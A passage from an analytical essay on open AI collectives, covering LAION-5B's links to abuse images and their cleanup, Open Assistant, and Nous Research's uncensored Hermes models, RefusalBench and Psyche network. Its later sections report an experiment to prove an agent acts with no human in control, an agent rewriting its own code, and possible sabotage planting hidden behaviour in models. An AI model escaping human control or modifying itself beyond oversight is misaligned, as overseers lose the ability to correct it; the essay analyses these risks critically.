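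BigScience produced at least 16 papers besides those on BLOOM and ROOTS. Some of its work continued in a European Commission-funded research consortium on speech and text, and in two follow-up projects, BigLAM and BigCode. BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, built models that write code. It trained them on code whose licences permitted reuse, and let programmers check whether the collection included their work and ask for its removal. In 2023 it released StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, under a licence that restricted its use, as BLOOM's did.

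BigCode shows that safety practices can outlast the group that developed them if the people who know them move on together. It went further than BigScience by letting individuals withdraw their work. But two companies chose to back BigCode probably in part because it had the clearest commercial use of the follow-ups, which resembles channelling.

### How LAION chose 5.85 billion images

LAION's volunteers started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many pages give each image a short written description, which software can read aloud to blind people. The volunteers used programs to collect image addresses and descriptions, download the images on about 300 small rented computers at a time, and discard very small files and very short descriptions. Members of the Discord server also helped download and process images on their own machines.

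They then used OpenAI's CLIP to check that each caption fitted its picture. CLIP turns the picture into one list of numbers, i, and the caption into another, t. The programs measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction:

similarity = (i · t) / (|i| |t|)

LAION scored image-caption pairs on a scale from −1 to 1, keeping English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion images. The finished data set contains web addresses and captions but no images, so anyone training a model on it has to download the images from the original sites.

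LAION relied on software for safety as well, because viewing every image at one per second, without breaks, would take a person about 185 years. It used CLIP to search for illegal images and remove them. It kept pornographic and otherwise offensive images but labelled them, so that researchers could study them and other users could exclude them. Its detector marked about 3% of the images as pornographic or sexualized. *LAION-5B* acknowledges that such filters are "far from perfect" and strongly advises people to use the data only for academic research.

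LAION advised against using its LAION-5B data set in deployed systems, but a main sponsor was already doing so. Stability AI, which had paid for the work along with Hugging Face, released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, two months before the LAION-5B paper appeared. The paper then cited Stable Diffusion, the most popular deployed system using the data set, as evidence that the data set was useful. No public record shows that Stability asked for looser filters or a quicker release, but LAION had little reason to insist on its advice when a main sponsor was ignoring it.

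Google treated similar data more cautiously. It trained the first version of its image generator, Imagen, partly on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection. Imagen's developers audited that collection, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged it unfit for public use. In 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a Google spokesperson said the company had never released that model. Google had a reputation to protect and could do without one model, while LAION existed to release data.

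### The warnings and the Stanford investigation

LAION's leaders knew early on that their filters might miss illegal images. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's Discord server how it handled them. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, replied that members had tried to remove them but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, which hosted a copy. One of LAION's engineers answered in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images on forums since April 2023.

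Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, found another suspicious caption and told David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse. Thiel set out to measure how much child sexual abuse material LAION-5B linked to in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). US law generally forbids researchers to look at such images, so he needed a way to identify them without seeing them.

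Thiel used hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have already identified. Changing a single pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash, so it finds only exact copies. Resizing or compressing a picture barely changes a perceptual hash, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Thiel started with entries that LAION's own detector had rated as unsafe and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view the images, checked the matches. Thiel then looked for similar images elsewhere in the data set, which could reveal pictures not yet on any list.

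The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the search covered more than 32 million entries. Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a significant undercount because many links were dead, the lists of known images were incomplete and LAION's detector made mistakes. The researchers reported the addresses to US and Canadian authorities so that the sites could remove the images.

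The images were a minute share of the data set. Thiel thought they probably had some influence on image generators, but he did not claim that they explained why the generators could produce abusive pictures. A model can also produce such pictures by combining what it has learned about adults and about children. Thiel was particularly worried about images that appeared repeatedly, because a model might learn to reproduce a real victim's likeness. Including the images in the data set also harmed the people in them, regardless of any effect on models.

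In Fortune (2023), Thiel said his impression was that enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the data set. He credited LAION for trying to filter it but faulted it for apparently not consulting child safety experts first. That criticism seems fair, because hash lists and PhotoDNA existed well before LAION-5B and Vencu's remark shows that LAION had recognized the danger. The volunteers who built this huge collection didn't know how specialists look for abuse images, and nobody in the group was responsible for finding out.

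### The withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION took its data sets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and urged everyone who had copies to delete or clean them. It complained that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg instead of from the researchers, who had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn an organisation before they go public, so the complaint has some merit, but it would be stronger if LAION and Hugging Face had dealt with the 2022 report more quickly.

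The withdrawal is only limited evidence of LAION's priorities. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION acknowledged that European privacy law required it to delete such data immediately. Its actions over the next eight months are better evidence, because it could have abandoned the data set or removed only the links that Stanford had found.

In March 2023 LAION had computed hashes for all its original images, to stop people from swapping in altered pictures at the same web addresses. It could now compare these with the lists held by child protection organisations, without opening a single link. LAION published the results:

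| Who supplied the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | about 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | about 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links matched more than one list, so the total without duplicates was 2,236. LAION had already been working with the Internet Watch Foundation before the Stanford report. With the foundation's lists alone, it would have found fewer than 1% of these links, so the volunteers needed more than one group of outside experts.

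LAION went too far when it called 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse images in the data set and said the figure refuted claims of many thousands. The figure may be too high for images the organisations already knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. But it sets no limit on abuse images that nobody had yet identified, because those have no hash on any list.

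The new version, Re-LAION-5B, comes in two forms. LAION removed about 65 million entries from one and 176 million from the other, which leaves out most pornography. Removing so many entries also addressed a danger 404 Media had pointed out, that someone could find the illegal links by comparing the old and new versions. LAION also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported. People who want either version now have to state their affiliation and agree to terms, which is a considerable concession for a group founded to make data freely available.

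LAION could not recall the copies that others had made or the models they had trained. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time of the cleaned release. The model had been public for almost two years, so many people had their own copies. Thiel had come to think that LAION's data sets should be scrapped, with perhaps a few copies kept for research.

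### Open Assistant

The closest LAION came to alignment research was Open Assistant, a volunteer effort to build a free alternative to ChatGPT. It began in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes its aim as opening up research on aligning language models with human values, intentions and preferences. Companies that used RLHF mostly kept their example answers and rankings private.

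More than 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 ratings. One volunteer wrote a request, several others answered it as the assistant, and others ranked the answers. The organizers used this data to train versions of EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's LLaMA.

Open Assistant's volunteers could flag a message as hateful, sexual or otherwise inappropriate, or as containing personal details, and moderators could remove it. But a harmful request still needed an answer, and what the assistant learned from it depended on who replied and how others ranked the reply. The volunteers were not representative of the public, and most of those who answered a survey were young men. The project relied on written guidelines and the volunteers' goodwill. Companies also use ordinary people's rankings, but they can train the people they pay, check their work and hire specialists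 for dangerous subjects.

The organizers declared Open Assistant complete in October 2023 and stopped collecting messages. They had published what they set out to publish, and there was less need for a volunteer-built assistant after Meta released chat versions of its Llama 2 models in July, trained on more than a million human comparisons. Open Assistant's data remained useful because anyone could inspect and reuse it. The volunteers had made RLHF easier to study but hadn't investigated whether it would keep a more capable system under control, which was what EleutherAI's founders most wanted to know.

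### LAION in 2026

LAION lost a reliable sponsor when Stability AI ran into financial trouble, but it survived. Its model development had never depended on Stability alone, since the German public supercomputer at Jülich had also supplied processor time. As of December 2026, LAION's *News & releases* lists a large collection of captioned sound recordings, a 13-million-hour video data set and a project with the chip maker Intel on recognizing emotions. University researchers co-authored the newest releases. None of the 14 titles listed there mentions safety or alignment, although LAION's announcements about cleaning LAION-5B are elsewhere on its website.

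LAION is still a loose organisation. In a list of proposed projects, it wrote that it claimed no ownership of them and that "the people that build the projects own these projects". This helps attract volunteers, but it leaves unclear who has to act when somebody reports a problem with a finished data set.

LAION also treated copyright holders differently from BigScience. When a German photographer asked LAION to leave out his pictures in 2023, it billed him $979, arguing that his copyright claim was unjustified. A Hamburg court sided with LAION the following year, under a rule that lets research organisations copy works to analyse them. BigScience had sometimes asked for permission where it might not have needed it.

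### Was this safety work?

The charge that both groups neglected alignment came from EleutherAI, a peer. Phang and colleagues did credit LAION's pornography detector and BigScience's licence as more limited safety work. They also knew BigScience first-hand, since three of the five authors (Phang, Leo Gao and Stella Biderman) are listed as contributors to BigScience's BLOOM model.

Phang and colleagues were broadly right about alignment. BigScience's evaluation and interpretability researchers studied what BLOOM's internal signals showed about different languages, but they were not looking for deception or dangerous goals. LAION's Open Assistant used the word "alignment" prominently, but it started after Phang and colleagues had written their paper, and its main product was data for making chatbots more helpful.

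The lack of an alignment programme doesn't mean that the two groups neglected safety. LAION-5B linked to images of abuse, and better control of the data would have spared the people in them some further harm. Carlini's work on the Pile showed that models can also repeat private text from their training data, so choosing that text carefully and tracing its sources protects people in a way that studying the model later cannot. BigScience did this work before training, when it could still leave text out.

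EleutherAI later moved closer to this view when its researchers filtered dangerous knowledge out of training data for *Deep Ignorance*. Developers can only do that after working out what the data contains, a skill that BigScience's members had tried to develop and LAION had lacked. Good data governance can therefore reduce even some severe risks of misuse.

| | BigScience | LAION | EleutherAI before 2023 |
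|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | French public supercomputer; Hugging Face staff | Hugging Face and Stability AI; German public supercomputer | Processors from Google, CoreWeave and Stability AI |
| Main safety concern | Unfair or harmful use; the rights of people in the data | Illegal and offensive images | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
| Main precaution before release | Choosing sources, withholding some data, a restrictive licence | Automatic filters and labels | Judging that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe |
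| Who could act afterwards | Nobody with formal responsibility | A registered non-profit | A few informal leaders |

EleutherAI differed from BigScience and LAION more in its aims than in its results, since it had published little alignment research by the end of 2022. BigScience had the least ambitious idea of safety relative to EleutherAI's fears, but it did more than either of the others to put its idea into practice before releasing a model.

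## What happened to safety when Nous Research took venture capital?

Nous Research, the last of the four collectives, wants each user to set the conditions on how its models are used, whereas BigScience set them itself. Nous has raised about $160 million from investors since January 2024. It doesn't seem to have given up an alignment programme to get the money, because there is no sign that it ever had one. The investors funded its growth from modifying other companies' models to making a popular AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. An agent can do more harm than a model that only writes text, so Nous's lack of interest in catastrophic risk matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023.

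### From a Discord group to a $1.5 billion company

The volunteers came together in 2022 and founded the company in 2023, according to *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article on the company's finances. It names Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra as the founders. The earliest releases that Nous Research lists date from the second half of 2023 and include a retrained version of Meta's Llama 2, a model that interprets images, and a paper on YaRN, a method that lets a model take in longer texts.

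Investors arrived soon afterwards:

| Date | Amount | Main investors | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2025 (seed rounds) | About $20 million | Distributed Global, North Island Ventures, Delphi | Not reported |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Paradigm | $1 billion, for a planned cryptocurrency token |
| October 2026 | $90 million | Robot Ventures, Union Square Ventures, Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft's venture fund M12 and others | $1.5 billion, for the company |

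The total is more than thirty times what the EleutherAI Institute received in its first two years.

Nous had ties to cryptocurrency well before Paradigm, a large crypto investor, backed it. Quesnelle had been lead engineer at Eden Network, which builds blockchain infrastructure. CypherHunter's *on Jan 10, 2024, Nous Research raised $5.2 million*, an entry in a crypto fundraising database, lists Balaji Srinivasan, a former executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, among the first backers.

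Some volunteers became founders, and by April 2025 the company had a team of about twenty. Neither Schwartz nor Dina reports how many of the other unpaid contributors got jobs, or whether any got shares in the company whose reputation they had helped to build. Outsiders still contribute, and in autumn 2026 Nous Research received nearly 1,000 entries in a contest to write plug-ins for its agent.

### The case for a model that follows its user

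Nous Research says its mission is to advance human rights and freedoms by spreading open models and "supporting their unrestricted availability and use". In *Freedom at the frontier*, its announcement of Hermes 3, the company complained that many commercial models refuse simple questions or impose some authority's morality. It called Hermes 3 "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable".

The best argument for this view is that a few companies now choose the values of models that a large share of the world consults, and the people who use those models can't vote on the choice or change it. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) adds that the leading laboratories have very similar worldviews. If most agents are built on their models, a blind spot in one is likely to be shared by all of them, and they may all fail at once. A world with many differently trained models would be less fragile.

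Nous also has evidence that a model maker's values can serve a government. It wrote 803 questions on subjects such as surveillance, democracy and free expression, and listed two to four facts that a good answer to each should contain. Another company's model judged the answers without being told which model had written them. To mark an answer as propaganda, the judge had to quote a phrase that presented the Chinese state's account as fact. It marked 22% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as propaganda, compared with about 15% from two other Chinese models and less than 1% from the American and European models.

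Nous chose subjects on which the Chinese government has an official position, so the test was bound to be hardest on Chinese models. Still, anyone who wants models to follow their makers' values has to explain what users should do about a maker like this one. Nous's answer is to publish model weights so that people can retrain the models.

The obvious objection to a model that follows its user is that it can harm other people, for example by helping the user defraud a pensioner. Teknium and colleagues had answered in 2024 that safeguards belong in the system around the model. But people who download the weights build that system themselves, so those who most need restraining can choose to leave the safeguards out.

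Nous can reply that its releases add little to this danger. A little retraining usually removes safeguards like Llama's refusals, so a determined attacker could do it without Nous's help. This is a good argument when the attacker is skilled, but it is weaker for everyone else, because a finished model that rarely refuses saves them a good deal of trouble.

User-directed alignment doesn't address loss of control. Nous argues about whose wishes a model should follow, while EleutherAI's founders feared a very capable system that didn't reliably follow anyone's. Giving users more authority over such a system wouldn't help, because the system would follow their instructions only as long as doing so suited its own goal.

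### How Nous trains Hermes and measures refusals

Hermes 4 came out in August 2025, four months after Paradigm's investment. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* describes how Nous made most of its training text with other models. In one typical sequence, a program takes a passage from the web and has a model rewrite it in another form, such as turning an encyclopaedia article into a rap song. A model then writes an instruction based on the result, another answers it, and a third grades the answer, usually for coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. If the answer fails, the program tries again until an answer passes or the program runs out of attempts.

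Nous generated many solutions to reasoning tasks and used about a thousand different automatic checkers to decide which to keep. The finished data set has about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens. Nous used it to retrain two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a smaller model from Alibaba.

The new money shows in how much computing power Nous used. Retraining the largest Hermes 4 model took 71,616 GPU-hours, about 34 times as many as the final run for the Hermes 3 model of the same size, and it used newer, faster chips. Schwartz had reported that much of Paradigm's $50 million would go toward computing power.

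VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* gives these scores on RefusalBench, the company's own test, which rewards answering except in three categories of harm:

| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, reasoning mode | 57.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 17.67% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% |

Hermes 4 still fell short on more than two-fifths of the test, so "uncensored" is an exaggeration. The score is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety because, outside the three exempt categories, it rises as much when a model helps a criminal as when it answers a novelist's question about crime. Nous therefore counts as failures some refusals that most developers would consider successes.

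According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, Nous created RefusalBench in pursuit of models that can be "aligned to your values". Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents a record score on RefusalBench as evidence that the model is helpful and aligned to the user. The announcement gives no results from tests of deception, dangerous knowledge or resistance to misuse. Nous does publish every answer its models give during evaluation, which few companies do, so outside researchers can look for problems Nous did not test for.

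Nous has published little else about safety. In August 2026, its index of products and research included development principles and a research thesis but no safety policy. One of its eleven job openings that September, *Machine Learning Engineer, Evals*, was for someone to build tests of what its agents can do.

### How Psyche trains one model in many places

Nous's most original work is an attempt to train models without the large clusters that made EleutherAI dependent on CoreWeave. Training on many GPUs normally needs very fast connections because the machines have to exchange an update for every parameter after each step. For a model with 36 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each exchange is 72 gigabytes, which would take almost ten minutes to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. Hermes 4 took 9,000 steps, so data transfer would add sixty days to a similar run.

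Nous developed a method called DisTrO that, by its account, reduces the data by several orders of magnitude. If the reduction is a thousandfold, each transfer takes about half a second and the waiting shrinks to under an hour and a half. Psyche is the network that uses DisTrO, and a run on it goes roughly like this:

1. Nous chooses a model, a data set and the training settings. A smart contract on the Solana blockchain keeps track of the run. (A smart contract is a program that many computers run together, so that no single one of them can falsify its records.)
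2. Each node, meaning a group of GPUs in one place, processes a different batch of text and works out how the parameters should change.
3. The nodes compress these changes with DisTrO and send them directly to one another over the internet. They start on the next batch in the meantime, so little time is lost.
4. Every node combines the changes it has received and updates its copy of the model. The nodes repeat the process until training ends.

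Nous first used Psyche to train Consilience, a new 40-billion-parameter model, in what it described as the largest distributed training run of its kind. It then used Psyche to train Hermes 4.3, which it built on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. That run used 24 nodes and processed about 144,000 tokens a second. Nous also trained the same model in the ordinary way and reported that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This is strong evidence that the engineering works at that size, though the best models of 2026 require far more computation to train.

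The 24 nodes were in data centres rather than volunteers' homes. When Schwartz wrote about the plan in 2025, the method could already use consumer GPUs, but Nous intended to start with people who had access to data centres. It has not said who owned the nodes or what it paid their owners.

### What the token is for, and who can stop a run

Malhotra told Schwartz that Nous wanted people to contribute idle processors "less as a donation but more as a transaction". Nous could use a cryptocurrency token to pay them small amounts across many countries. In April 2025, it had not decided whether to issue its own token or pay in Solana's currency. Paradigm's valuation was based on a token that The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* describes as "yet-to-launch". Dina's report on the October 2026 round doesn't mention a token.

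Malhotra also hoped the blockchain would discourage sabotage. A dishonest contributor could send back changes that damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Blockchains can keep accurate records even when some participants lie, but a record of who sent what doesn't prove the contribution was honest. Schwartz noted that it was unclear whether Nous could fully prevent such sabotage and still train as efficiently as a single data centre.

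Nous Research wrote in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that runs happen under the smart contracts "with no human intermediary". In the same post it announced which models it would train next and on what data, so people at Nous still make the important decisions. It didn't say who can halt a run once it has started. Node owners can presumably withdraw their machines, and programmers can check the published code to see whether Nous has kept a power to pause.

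For anyone worried about loss of control, there is a drawback whether or not Nous can stop a training run. If it can, the network depends on one company and is less decentralized than advertised. If nobody can, a run that turned out to be dangerous would continue as long as enough contributors were being paid. A mature network of this kind would also make it harder to enforce the international ban that Connor Leahy now campaigns for, because inspectors can find a few giant data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. None of this is urgent while Psyche is retraining mid-sized models that companies have already published.

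### A different kind of dependence

Psyche could solve part of EleutherAI's problem, its dependence on one supplier of GPUs. Pfeffer and Salancik argue that a supplier has power over a group with few alternatives, and Psyche has many because it can use any data centre. No single GPU owner could have delayed Hermes 4.3 by a year, the way CoreWeave's late cluster delayed GPT-NeoX-20B.

But until Nous earns enough from customers or issues a token that people want to buy, it has to pay contributors with investors' money. This money is more flexible than donated processors, since Nous can spend it on salaries as well as machines. But the investors expect a profit, which neither Google nor CoreWeave expected from EleutherAI. Conjecture's founders limited their investors' influence by keeping most of the votes. Schwartz and Dina don't report who controls Nous's board.

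A token would add its own pressure. Its price would depend on demand for the network, so holders would want Psyche to train as many models as possible and would lose money if Nous cancelled a large run because of safety concerns.

Nous depends at least as heavily on the companies whose models it retrains. Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance paid for most of the computation behind its recent releases, and any of them could stop publishing weights. Nous tried to train a model from scratch with Consilience, but went back to using another developer's model for Hermes 4.3. Its newest shareholders also have interests in its choices. Nvidia gains from any popular open software that keeps GPUs in use, much as CoreWeave gained from EleutherAI's models.

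### Did the money move Nous's priorities?

Nous described its aims in nearly the same words before and after Paradigm invested. It called Hermes 3, released in August 2024, "neutrally-aligned" and "uncensored", and a year later it called Hermes 4 "neutrally aligned" and "unencumbered by censorship". Because the position predates the investment, Paradigm can't have caused it.

An influence from the first investors, who came in seven months before Hermes 3, is harder to rule out. There is little evidence about the period before they invested. The group's 2023 releases show an interest in making models more useful, and none has a title about alignment. Dillon Rolnick, the chief executive, recalled in 2026 that Nous started out by retraining Llama to follow each user's views. That account suited his purpose, since he was announcing a fundraising round, but it agrees with what the group published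 at the time.

After releasing Hermes 3, Nous Research published a post that called fear of AI understandable and argued for transparent development. Another post, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, described an experiment in proving that an AI agent was acting with no human in control. Nous was looking for ways to show that it had built the kind of system alignment researchers worry about, one that nobody can control. Its members had evidently thought about autonomy and did not share EleutherAI's view of the danger.

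So the money did not displace an alignment priority. The investors more likely chose Nous because they already liked what it was doing. Paradigm's Arjun Balaji praised its "open, community-oriented approach", and people who finance cryptocurrencies tend to distrust central control. The investors may have influenced the decision to use a blockchain, though. Malhotra said the founders had hesitated to use one until their research on distributed training succeeded. But Nous had taken money from crypto investors in January 2024, and PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's article on the company dates the publication of DisTrO to that August. The investors may have encouraged the research, or backed people who were already planning it.

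The clearest change since the funding is in Nous's products. In February 2026 it released Hermes Agent, which remembers projects, writes reusable instructions for itself as it works, and can run on models from many companies. Nous says people have copied it more than 24 million times and estimates that it accounts for about 2.5% of all tokens language models process worldwide. The $90 million is for a version to sell to businesses.

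The agent undermines one of Nous's arguments. In 2024 Teknium and colleagues argued that a model on its own does very little in the world. By that reasoning, safeguards belong in exactly the kind of system Nous now builds. In 2026 Nous had its agent rewrite the agent's own code, using 1,393 subordinate agents over about nineteen hours of activity, for roughly $19,300. The company's home page advertises an agent that improves itself and doesn't mention any limits on what the agent may do, though separate documentation explains how to configure it.

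A second change came in November 2026, when Nous used the results of its propaganda test to retrain Alibaba's model "to reinforce Western values". The new model, Arete-27B, adopted the Chinese state's account in 0.9% of its answers, down from 22%, and its average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Much of the improvement was in accuracy, which most users would welcome whatever their politics. But Nous had promised to align models to individuals, and it was now choosing the values itself. It defended this by saying that laboratories should make models that fit their own worldviews.

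Money may have influenced Nous's decision to publish Arete. The release came a month after Nous raised funds to sell to businesses, and its post discussed American officials' worries about Chinese models. A retrained Qwen is easier to sell to a cautious American company than the original. Nous has not said that investors or customers asked for Arete, and it kept offering its user-aligned models.

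Nous never made safety a priority, and doing so now would be expensive. When it was a Discord group, its members would have lost only some attention by delaying a release. Today a long delay would hurt a company valued at $1.5 billion largely because its agent is popular. Business customers could still push Nous toward safety, since a company that lets an agent into its files will want to limit what the agent can do and see a record of what it did. Those controls would protect the customer first, but they would also put safeguards around the model, as Nous recommended in 2024.
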